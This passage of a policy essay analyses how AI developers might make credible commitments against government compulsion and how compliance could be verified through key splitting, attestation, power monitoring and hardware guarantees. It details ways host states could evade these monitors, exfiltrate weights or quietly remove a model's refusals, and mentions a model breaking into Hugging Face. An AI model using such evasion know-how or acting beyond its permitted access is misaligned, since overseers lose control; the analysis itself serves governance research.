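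All these measures fail if a state can order the developer to change its product. A British technical capability notice might require a company to start keeping data it now deletes. American police have less power. They can make a provider preserve existing records for 90 days at a time while they seek a warrant, but they can't make it record future conversations. A judge can still order a company to stop deleting data, as happened in OpenAI's copyright case, though that order didn't cover conversations the company never stored.

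Storing no conversations also makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic stores Fable 5 conversations for 30 days because an attacker may split a harmful request into many innocent-looking ones. Developers will therefore probably offer zero storage mainly to vetted customers, and ordinary users will have to rely on a promise to delete their conversations.

### Giving up control after delivery

A developer can deliver a model's weights to the customer's own computers and keep no way to read, change or switch off that copy. If the developer's government later orders it to cut off foreigners, the customer's copy keeps working. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats openly published weights as a hedge of this kind, and distinguishes between relying on a service run by a foreign company and holding a model that can run under national control.

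Holding a copy of the model is a weaker hedge for the largest models. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, recommends running it on linked systems of 64 or more AI chips. Most institutions would have to rent such a system, often from a cloud company with its own host state. If the developer's government blocks newer versions, the copy may also be well behind what everyone else uses within a year.

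A developer that gives up control also can't enforce its usage policy, as Anthropic found when its limits on the Pentagon turned out to be purely contractual. It can't recall a model that proves dangerous, either. This may suit a foreign ministry that wants reliable service, but it is bad for people the ministry might use the model against.

### Splitting control of the weights

A developer could encrypt its model weights and divide the key among organisations in several countries to stop any one state from obtaining the weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) uses the term shared model governance for arrangements in which a model can be trained or run only if all the parties agree. A looser version requires only some of them to agree. No leading developer is known to have set up such a scheme across borders.

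The standard method for dividing a key dates from 1979. Suppose any three of five keyholders should be able to unlock the weights. The developer picks a random curve of the form y = a + bx + cx², where a is the key, and gives each holder one point on it. Three points determine the curve, and therefore a. Any two points are consistent with every possible value of a, so two holders together learn nothing about the key.

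Now suppose that each holder has an independent 10% chance each year that its government compels it to give up its share. The chance that governments compel at least three of them in the same year is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9%, against 10% for a single holder of the whole key.

That figure assumes that a state can use a share only in the year it obtains it. If shares never change, a government can keep one and wait for others. Each holder then has a 41% chance of giving up its share within five years, and the chance that at least three do so is 33%, not much lower than the 41% for a single keyholder. The holders can prevent this by replacing their shares every year with new ones that don't combine with the old, which lowers the five-year risk to about 4%.

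A higher threshold makes the weights harder to steal but easier to block. Under a three-of-five rule, three governments would have to order their keyholders to refuse before the developer lost access. Under a four-of-five rule, two governments would be enough, and the yearly chance of that is about 8%. A developer worried about orders to withhold a model should therefore not just pick the highest threshold.

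The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that governments act independently. If three of the keyholders are in the United States, Britain and Australia, and there is a 10% chance each year that those governments act together, the risk is back at 10%. If only two of the five are in allied states that act together, it is about 2.8%. The developer should therefore choose countries with little in common, but its own government is least likely to tolerate keyholders in such countries. American export rules treat passing on a decryption key much like passing on the technology it unlocks, so a licence requirement for weights might prevent the scheme from starting.

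A model has to be decrypted before it can run, so a state that seizes a working data centre may be able to copy the weights from memory without asking any keyholder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two ways to reduce this risk. Developers could encrypt the weights so that only particular chips can unlock them. They could also keep a small but essential part of the model, such as one layer, in a separate data centre that every answer has to pass through, so that a state that ordered the main data centre to hand over the model would get only part of it.

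Hardware could add protection by destroying its own secrets when someone tampers with it. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that commercial systems still fall well short of resisting a state that physically holds the machines, although the gap is narrowing. Respondents to the survey by Gekker and colleagues ranked a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth in importance, which reflects how much they want one. Patell and Guest consider escrow one of their most speculative options.

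The state may not need the missing part of the model if it can train a replacement. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) measured how much more training it took to recover a model's original performance from part of the model and all its training data. The difficulty depended less on how many parameters were missing than on their type and location. Recovery was also harder for agents that learned by trial and error, because the record of the trained agent's behaviour was unavailable. The experiments used small image classifiers and game-playing agents, so the results are only a rough guide to today's models. A host state would also have access to the developer's staff, who know how they built the model.

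Those staff could refuse. jhallard argues that a government can replace a board but can't make researchers try their best. But this protection shrinks as labs automate their research, because a company that depends on 15 executives is much easier to pressure than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers.

Finally, keyholders can lose their shares. Suppose each has a 5% chance of losing theirs in a given year. A five-of-five rule would reduce the yearly chance of compulsion to one in 100,000, but the developer would have a 23% chance each year of losing the weights for good. Under a three-of-five rule, that chance is about 0.1%. A developer that keeps a spare copy of the whole key as a backup restores the single point of failure that the scheme was meant to remove.

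### Promising notice and a court challenge

Many companies promise to tell users about government demands when the law allows it, and to challenge demands they think unlawful. Notice lets users hire their own lawyers or stop using the service. A challenge makes the government defend its order before a judge, who may narrow it. If the company's lawyers defeated a third of the orders that would otherwise succeed, c in the earlier formula would fall from 90% to 60%, and the chance that a promise survives five years would rise from 79% to 86%.

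The European Commission wrote such duties into its 2021 contract clauses for sending data abroad. The foreign recipient must notify the European sender of a demand, review whether it is lawful, challenge it if there are reasonable grounds, and appeal where appropriate. Users can sue to enforce most of these duties, which provides the kind of outside enforcement that Schelling thought a believable promise needs.

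The value of a promise to contest government orders depends on the courts that hear the case. Yahoo contested an order and lost, while facing a fine that would have doubled every week. A gag order can delay notice until it is useless, and a developer in China has no independent court to go to. Foreign customers should also check what the promise covers, because a promise to challenge "unlawful" orders doesn't extend to lawful orders the company dislikes or to informal requests, such as the one that delayed GPT-5.6.

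Developers could close that last gap with little effort by promising never to restrict, alter or hand over a model without a written order. The government would then have to issue an order that a court can review. The company risks a harsher outcome, because an official who is refused a quiet favour may order more than the favour involved, as Anthropic learned in February and June.

### Changing who owns and controls the company

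A developer can give control of an asset to a company that the developer's own government can't easily compel. From 2016 Microsoft sold a German version of its cloud in which a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom controlled access to customers' data, and Microsoft's staff needed the subsidiary's permission. The aim was to keep the data out of Microsoft's control and therefore beyond American warrants. No court is known to have tested the design. The service lacked some features of Microsoft's ordinary cloud, and Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed it in 2021.

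This kind of separation would protect an AI developer's stored data better than its models, because the engineers who train and update the models usually work for the parent company. American officials raised the same problem about TikTok's American subsidiary. A foreign trustee also brings in a second state that can issue its own orders. Trusts and foundations with power over a company's board can help directors resist shareholders who want to drop a safety policy, but they give directors no legal ground for disobeying a government.

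### Public tripwires

A tripwire is an announced arrangement that makes a breach visible, such as a warrant canary. A developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of every model it serves, a short code that changes if even one number in the weights changes. If an order then forced it to send one customer's requests to an altered copy, that copy's fingerprint wouldn't match the published one. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, customers would need attestation from the chip to check this.

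Tripwires help against secret orders but not open ones. They also produce false alarms, because every ordinary update changes the fingerprint and a careless company will eventually publish the wrong one. A state with strong secrecy laws could order the developer to keep publishing the old fingerprint, though compelling a lie may be harder than compelling silence, as with canaries.

### Leaving a market

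Apple had promised not to weaken its encryption, and it kept that promise by withdrawing a feature from Britain. An AI developer that announced in advance that it would do the same might receive fewer government orders to provide access, because officials would expect to lose the service without gaining the access. The threat to withdraw is most believable when the country is a small market for the company and the product is important to the country.

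To escape its host state, a developer would have to move its researchers, chips and weights abroad, and the government can block each of these moves. The United States could issue an export order covering the weights on the day the company announced its plans, and China could bar a company's founders from travelling, as it did with Manus.

### Why a promise to keep testing can't be made unbreakable

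These measures all work by removing an ability, so they help only with promises not to do something. For example, a company can't hand over a conversation it never stored. But promises to test every new model, report incidents or keep a safety team require the company to keep acting, and nobody can remove its ability to stop.

The nearest substitute is to make some later step depend on the testing. If independent testers hold enough shares of a model's key to block its release, and agree to use them only after running their tests, the developer can't release that model's weights untested. But it can still train another model outside the scheme. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses proposals to share control over starting training runs, which would prevent this if they covered every large collection of chips the developer could use. Even then, a government that wanted an untested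 model for its own use could order the developer to train it on government computers.

A weaker approach is for the developer to give an outside institute several years of irrevocable funding in advance. This keeps the testers employed, but they still need access to the models, which either the developer or its host state can refuse.

### Laws that forbid a protective design

Any of these designs is lawful only until a legislature or regulator decides otherwise, as Britain's Parliament did when it created technical capability notices. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the EU's AI Act will require providers of those systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, for the reasonable purpose of investigating failures. A safety rule like this can make it illegal to honor a promise to keep no records, even if no agency intends to spy on users.

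Governments can also use their power as customers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that American officials were developing procurement rules that would require AI suppliers to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to give up its usage limits before any dispute arose. It could still refuse to sell to the government, but after the Anthropic case it would have to consider what else it might lose by refusing.

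### Antitrust law and joint pauses

A developer willing to pause only if its rivals also pause faces a legal obstacle even without a government order. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. An agreement to stop developing and releasing models looks very much like an agreement to limit output. The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that the binding commitments, verification, penalties for cheating and other features that would make a pause work would also prove that an illegal agreement existed.

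The antitrust risk of a pause depends on its form. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, the others should stop similar work. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) compares four versions. If each developer decides for itself, there is little risk because there is no agreement. OpenAI paused its own training this way after its model broke into Hugging Face in July, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). A contract between developers carries the greatest risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, although one developer's failed test would still restrict another's output. If a statute requires the pause, there is no antitrust problem.

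A safety motive may not protect a developer from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good. Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

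In September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as writing that the government would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that there was no need to wait for one. On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, alleging an illegal agreement. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. The plaintiffs have no internal documents, and executives can publicly support the same goal without having agreed to anything. But OpenAI had also confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google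 DeepMind for several weeks, which gives the plaintiffs evidence beyond the executives' public statements.

The companies are unlikely to get the antitrust waiver soon. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would support one, and Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the sincerity of companies that seek regulation and an exemption together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration later called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Outside government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, since a pact among the leading companies could also keep their prices high and exclude newcomers.

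Some possible measures are narrower than an antitrust exemption. Felstead suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) that Congress could amend the law protecting joint research, which currently doesn't cover agreements to limit output. The Justice Department can also issue a business review letter, which gives its view of a specific plan in advance. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but several favoured such letters or other guidance. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. That is probably true of shared testing and incident reports, but much less certain for a pause. Even a favourable letter wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

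Antitrust law may also stop developers from resisting their government together. If every leading lab agreed to refuse the Pentagon the same uses, the Pentagon could not credibly threaten to switch supplier. But in 1990 the Supreme Court held that a group of Washington defence lawyers had broken antitrust law by jointly refusing new court appointments until the city raised their fees. AI companies could argue that, unlike the lawyers, they weren't asking for money. Few general counsels would want to rely on that distinction, because the Justice Department, which enforces antitrust law, is part of the government they would be refusing.

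### Is a company beyond its government's reach a danger?

A developer that no state can compel might be worse than one that can be compelled. Its leaders answer to investors and may be wrong about how safe their models are. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that AI companies will probably gain political and economic power and use it to resist restraint, possibly with the help of their own persuasive models. In April 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argued that no institution could compel a leading lab to change, delay or withdraw a model. Two months later, Lutnick's letter forced two models offline in an evening. Even people who think that power was used badly may be glad that it exists.

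A developer can resist some kinds of order without resisting all of them. A state that can't obtain the weights or secretly retrain a model can still cut the power to a data centre, ban a release or prosecute the company's executives. Amodei took roughly this position. He refused to remove two limits for the Pentagon, yet argued that government should be able to block dangerous models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Developers who want to be able to defend such limits should design them so that the state can easily stop a model but can't easily repurpose it. Publishing the weights doesn't achieve this, because nobody can stop a model once its weights are public.

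There is also evidence that written limits fail to restrain officials. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examined systems including Lavender, which the Israeli military used to select targets, and Flock Safety's number-plate readers. It found that users can neglect or bypass safeguards that depend on their own compliance. It advises developers to assume that governments will repurpose what they buy, and to build technical limits into the product.

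This reply doesn't cover every case. A country under attack may have a legitimate need for a model that foreign keyholders refuse to unlock, and those keyholders have no better democratic mandate than the developer's chief executive. But legislatures can forbid any of these designs, so a developer that adopts one is still subject to the law. The design makes it harder for a minister or cabinet secretary to compel the developer with only a letter, and leaves them the option of asking the legislature to pass a statute. The argument loses its force if AI companies become powerful enough to stop that statute from passing.

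## Checking compliance when the host state may be the violator

A foreign government that relies on a developer to split a key or delete logs has only the developer's word that this was done, unless it can check. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. A national regulator inspecting a company can call on the courts and the police, but a foreign government inspecting an AI developer may find that the state ordered the breach and is helping to hide it. Britain examined Huawei's code on British soil, but inspectors of an AI developer would mostly work inside the host state, which would control their visas and their access to buildings.

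In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) assume that the chip designer, chip factory, cloud company and developer may all deceive inspectors together on their government's orders. Computer security normally depends on trusting at least one of those parties. To be confident of compliance, the inspectors have to confirm four claims: the developer did the computing work it declared, that work followed the rules, the known data centres did no other large jobs, and there are no secret data centres.

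A state that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to catch it. Suppose inspectors would catch hidden work at a declared site 95% of the time but would find a secret site only 20% of the time. The state will build a secret site, so the chance of catching it is 20%.

Even a weak check can be worth having, because it turns some secret breaches into known ones. In the earlier example, a promise with a 79% chance of surviving five years was worth relying on only if breaches became public, because the loss from a breach was 5B if it stayed secret and 2B if it did not. If a check exposes two breaches in five, the average loss per breach falls to 3.8B, just under the 3.9B threshold, and relying on the promise becomes worthwhile.

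### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, begins with locating the chips. Each country declares its data centres and their AI chips in a registry. Inspectors visit, confirm the identity of a random sample of chips, and install cameras to prevent anyone from moving chips out between visits. Inspectors can then tell which chips are present, but to learn what the chips are doing, they have to examine individual machines using the methods described below.

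Suppose 5% of the machines at a declared site do hidden work. If inspectors check 59 machines at random, the chance that none of them does hidden work is 0.95^59, or about 4.9%, so the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. The same sample size is enough whether the site has 2,000 machines or 200,000.

The host state can lower the chance that inspectors detect hidden work. If one machine in 20 is used for it, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if a check reveals only what a machine is doing at that moment, the state could run the hidden work for one hour in ten. Each check would then have a 1 in 200 chance of detecting it, and 59 checks would have only a 26% chance. The state could also stop the hidden work when the inspectors apply for visas, or move it to an undeclared site, where the same 59 checks would find nothing however well the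 inspectors carried them out.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, but the world has tens of thousands of data centres, and one full of AI chips is hard to tell apart from the rest. A state could also spread a large training job over several small sites. Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings might work if only sites with more than about 50,000 AI chips mattered.

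Chip tracking has gaps too. Manufacturers sold millions of AI chips before anyone kept an international registry, and a state with its own chip factories could divert new ones. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists on-site inspection as the established way to confirm where exported chips are, with video tours as a less intrusive option. It also treats export checks as a trial run for wider AI agreements. But importing countries have a reason to admit inspectors because they want the next shipment, and few foreign governments have similar leverage over the United States.

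Inspections need no new technology, but their main limitation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. One well-known scheme for grading AI audits reserves its highest level for short-notice inspections combined with destructive testing of hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. Its designers call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

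Inspectors could also restrict what declared chips can do. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data at high speed, but a much smaller group can answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips and limiting the connections between the groups, so that the site could produce text for users but couldn't efficiently train a large model. Inspectors would check the network equipment and leave cameras behind, without reading any code. The host state could get around these limits by finding a way to train over slow connections, and researchers are already making progress on that for commercial reasons.

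### Signed records from the chips

Attestation is a signed statement about the software running on a chip. The chip starts up with approved basic software, which computes a short fingerprint of the model's code and weights and signs it with a secret key stored in the chip. A verifier can compare that fingerprint with the one recorded when a testing institute examined the model. If they match, the developer is running the tested model. Baker and colleagues would extend this to a full set of certificates showing which code and data produced each model.

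In principle, statements signed by a chip give a clearer view of what it did than any other method. But anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can sign false statements, and a host state can take the machines apart at its leisure. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), the makers of commercial AI chips do not design their protections to withstand physical attacks. Security against cheaper attacks has also been poor. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security component with a laptop in 2020, and Intel's own count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its technologies and AMD's. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

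The chip maker is another weak point because it usually decides which firmware counts as approved. If a secret US order forced Nvidia, an American company, to approve altered firmware, American data centres could produce false statements that passed every check. No such order is publicly known, but a gag order could hide one. American inspectors would have the same worry about Huawei's chips.

### Re-running part of a training job

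A developer can also prove how it trained a model by letting a verifier repeat part of the training. During training, the developer saves the weights at intervals and keeps the data, code and settings used in between. The verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the training steps from the saved weights and compares the result with the next save. The saved material contains everything needed to reproduce the model, so the re-run has to take place on computers that both sides trust.

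A cheater could splice together records of different training runs. The joins would be rare, and if only 3 of 1,000 training intervals contained one, re-running 59 chosen at random would catch a join only 17% of the time. Baker and colleagues would therefore also test every interval in a way that takes little computation, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights. A cheater could also submit training code that secretly loads finished weights hidden in the data. One defence is to make the developer process its data in a random order it didn't choose, which defeats any trick that depends on the order. This doesn't work for some reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which a model produces its own training data.

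Re-running confirms that the declared work happened. To rule out other work, the verifier has to compare the total declared work with what the chips could have done. This comparison can leave room for undeclared work. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that needed 10^25 operations on paper but took 1.5 × 10^25 in practice, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A developer could falsely claim to have repeated calculations and use the time for something else.

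### Watching power and network traffic

Sensors outside the chip avoid the need to trust it, and researchers tested several in 2026. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. Kimpson recorded the permitted work, answering prompts and sitting idle, and built a monitor that flagged anything different. On the test day it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among the permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds. The monitor needed no examples of cheating. Detectors trained on such examples had done worse against unfamiliar tricks, with detection falling to 43% in one study.

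The monitor's weak point is the recording of permitted work, because inspectors have to make it on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of those recordings, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training. It also raised fewer alarms on permitted work, so an inspector would have had no warning. The monitor still detected ordinary training, so a quick test would have suggested that it worked.

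The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every chip at a 10,000-chip site had false alarms at that rate, the site would have about 1,100 an hour, and a host state could dismiss a real alarm as another false one. Inspectors would probably have to look for simultaneous alarms on many chips.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much work a determined cheat could hide from a perfect power meter. The energy a calculation uses depends on the number format, the clock speed and the data, all of which the operator controls. A cheat can do the declared work as cheaply as possible, let the inspector assume that it was expensive, and spend the difference on hidden work. In simplified form, the limit on hidden work is

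hidden work ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared work + spare overhead] / r_hidden

where r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared calculation, r_hidden is the lowest cost of a hidden one, and spare overhead is energy saved on things like cooling. To take made-up numbers, if declared calculations cost between 1 and 1.5 units each and hidden ones cost 0.8, then 100 declared calculations leave room for about 62 hidden ones even with no spare overhead. The free time on the chips sets a second limit.

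On Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. This is a worst-case bound, but a cheating schedule they constructed hid work equal to at least 0.41 of capacity. The strictest additional checks, which included re-running the declared work under observed conditions, lowered the bound to 0.059 of capacity.

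If those figures held at a site with 10,000 chips, 0.41 would equal 4,100 chips working full time in secret, and 0.059 would equal 590. Baker and colleagues aim only to catch jobs that use thousands of chips for months, so the strictest version would be good enough at one such site. Even under that version, a state with ten sites could hide the equivalent of 5,900 chips if it could make them work together. Kimpson's monitor did much better than these limits suggest is possible against a determined cheat, because nobody in that experiment tuned the disguises to defeat the detector.

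Inspectors can also record the data that enters and leaves a site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design in which optical splitters copy the traffic on the fibre cables linking a data centre to the outside world. A device stores a timestamped fingerprint of all this traffic, and the operator must later account for it with declared work. Neither side has to trust the other's processors. By the paper's estimate, building a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

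The design does not address undeclared computing power. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a similar system for use between rival states. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, Cankaya accepts that this system fails if a government and its companies can build data centres that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya thinks the solutions to that problem are more political than technical. At a declared site, a state could still bypass the meter with a hidden power cable or generator, or carry data out on a drive, so outside sensors work only alongside cameras and physical inspection.

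### Hardware that enforces the rules

The methods above detect forbidden work, whereas flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) could also block it. A small secure processor would sit beside each AI chip inside a sealed case. The parties to an agreement would approve the rules and send them to the processor, which would check the chip's activity, sign reports for the verifier, and stop the chip if that activity broke a rule. Opening the case would disable the chip.

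A host state might corrupt a device's design before anyone builds it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, the last of three reports on flexHEGs, recall the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that each of two rival blocs could supply its own processor, and the device would lock unless both gave the same answer. Two sealed cases, one inside the other, could protect the part that compares the answers. For illustration, they suppose this might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

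A state could also doctor the devices at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose taking one finished device in 1,000 for detailed testing, which would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 doctored devices and an over 99% chance with 5,000. A state that wanted to train a large model in secret would need thousands of doctored devices, so it would probably be caught. But a single doctored device might be enough to steal a model's weights, and testing would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching it.

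*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that chips without the devices would remain in use for years. A state could also stockpile them. Aarne and Petrie propose registering them, so even these advanced devices would depend on inspectors being able to find old chips.

FlexHEGs could also create a new form of compulsion. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of security blocks into each future AI chip so that an authority could reliably switch it off. In June 2026 Lutnick was able to cut off two of Anthropic's models, but a government that secretly controlled the off-switches could shut down every AI data centre in a rival country. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc could use a deliberate flaw in the licensing mechanism to restrict the other's chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Foreign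 governments that fear American orders may reasonably prefer hardware that can only report and cannot shut chips down.

### Asking the people who know

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 names 529 and Google's on Gemini names 1,254. Data centre builders, chip suppliers and accountants may also notice things that contradict a declaration.

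Baker and colleagues would require a company to regularly send relevant employees to a building that the verifier controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the company and its government couldn't tell who had spoken. An employee could read the company's secret declaration about their own work on a screen that nobody else could see, and then tell the verifier whether it was true. Rewards and offers of asylum could encourage people to come forward.

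If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87% with 200 people involved and 14% with 15. A host state would therefore use a small, loyal team and watch it closely. It could also threaten whistleblowers' relatives or prosecute whistleblowers for revealing state secrets. China already restricts travel by some AI staff. As labs automate their research, whistleblowing will become a weaker check, and staff will have less power to refuse.

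Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the host state's consent. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from them. But intelligence agencies rarely show their evidence, so other countries have to trust them. Baker and colleagues suggest that under an agreement between the United States and China, a smaller country could rely on each of them to catch the other. That might work for a limit on training runs, which both would want to enforce. It wouldn't help a Japanese ministry that wanted to know whether an American developer had handed over Japanese data, because China would have little reason to tell it.

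### What is usable now

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each method would take to design and put in place. They assumed governments would respond as strongly as the United States did to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and had low confidence in most of their figures. Baker and colleagues gave judgements without dates.

| Method | Time needed, according to Scher and Thiergart | Judgement of Baker and colleagues |
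| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspections and chip counts | Under 1 year | Inspections for secret sites are only a supplement |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | Under 1 year | Not among their main methods |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Under 1 year | Nearly ready, but effectiveness unclear |
| Power signatures of approved work | Under 2 years | Unsolved technical problems |
| Confidential computing | 1–4 years | Current versions are probably hackable |
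| Re-running samples of training | 1–5 years | Few experimental tests |
| FlexHEGs | 2–5 years | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |

Both reports conclude that methods that depend on people are closest to ready, and that technical ones need years of work. They differ mainly over inspections. Scher and Thiergart emphasise physical access because it can replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues worry more that a state could hide a site from inspectors, so they want several independent methods that each cover all four claims.

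Aarne and Petrie are more optimistic. They think governments could introduce a basic flexHEG system fairly quickly and reach a high degree of assurance with enough time, but they give no dates and are assessing a technology they want to see built. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, falls in between. It estimates that serious effort could make checks on data centres possible "within a few years", using special hardware at each site and a data centre that both sides have verified.

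Baker and colleagues also interviewed 18 experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations, mainly to find errors in their analysis rather than to poll them on which methods would work. The interviews still strengthen the case against relying on the chips' own security. One hardware security expert said that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they got hold of. Another said it was very difficult to persuade chip companies to give up performance for security. A third interviewee, who had manufacturing experience, gave some reason for hope, saying that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design.

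There has been some progress since those reports. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a rough consensus on a minimum working system, in which devices are added to existing data centres and a sealed cluster checks the declared work. But the strongest experimental result comes from one chip running a small model, and the best measured limit on hidden work comes from an older chip. A government checking a rival state's compliance today would have to rely on inspectors, interviews and its own spies, with sensors as extra evidence.

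### Checking without learning secrets

To re-run a training job, a verifier needs the developer's weights, data and code. The developer will fear theft, and its government may regard the material as a military secret. The verifier has a host state too. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, is part of the British government, so an American lab that gave it weights would be giving them to a foreign state.

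Confidential computing could reduce this conflict. The two sides first agree on a test program and read its code. The developer then encrypts and supplies its model, and the verifier does the same with its test questions. The chip decrypts both in a sealed area, but only for the agreed program, and releases a signed result. The developer never learns the questions, so it can't prepare the model for them, and the verifier never obtains the weights. A result of only "pass" or "fail" can leak very little and is less likely than a detailed report to need an export licence. According to Baker and colleagues, the British institute has tried existing versions of the technology in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined.

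Whoever holds the machine that runs the test has the best chance of breaking into it. If the test runs in the developer's data centre, the host state may be able to forge a pass. If it runs in the verifier's data centre, the verifier's government may be able to extract the model's weights. A pilot between friendly organisations doesn't test either possibility.

Verification would depend less on the chip if both sides guarded the cluster. The verifier would supply and operate the computers in an inner room, while the developer's side controlled the outer room, blocked radio signals and searched people as they left. Human inspectors could investigate more flexibly than a fixed program, but they would remember what they saw. An AI agent could do the same work, and both sides could then erase its memory. Both would first have to trust the agent, though, and the company that trained it could be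 compelled by its own host state to tamper with it.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. That is plausible for a commercial training run, but much less so for a model on a classified military network, where the host state would object to any foreign device, however little information it released.

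### Promises that leave few traces

A state that hides a large training run has to hide thousands of chips, a large power supply and hundreds of people. But it could break many of the promises that foreigners rely on without having to hide anything on that scale.

| Promise | What a breach involves | What might reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not to train above a size limit | Thousands of chips for months | Chip counts, link limits, power readings, staff |
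| To release only tested models | Serving a different model | Matching fingerprints, if attestation is secure |
| To delete users' conversations | Keeping a copy | Attestation of the server's software, in part |
| Not to hand over the weights | Copying one file | Traffic records, staff |
| To forbid certain uses | A new contract or setting | Staff or the customer's own records |
| To disclose government orders | Silence | Leaks, court records |

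A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A fast connection between servers can transfer that in about ten seconds, and it fits on a drive small enough for an employee's pocket. The state that receives the copy can run it on a few machines. Baker and colleagues accept that power sensors could miss such small-scale use because it falls within their margin of error, and that it needs too few people for whistleblowing to be a reliable check. They think signed chip records or network taps might one day confirm that a model never left its assigned chips. Scher and Thiergart would keep the weights in a few closely monitored data centres, but the host state would be the insider best placed to defeat their security.

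Removing a model's refusals is fairly easy to hide because it takes far less computing than a full training run. A published fingerprint of the original model would reveal the change only to people who can check the copy they are using. Sensors can't detect a changed usage policy, because a model uses the same chips and about the same power whether it is summarising news reports or choosing targets.

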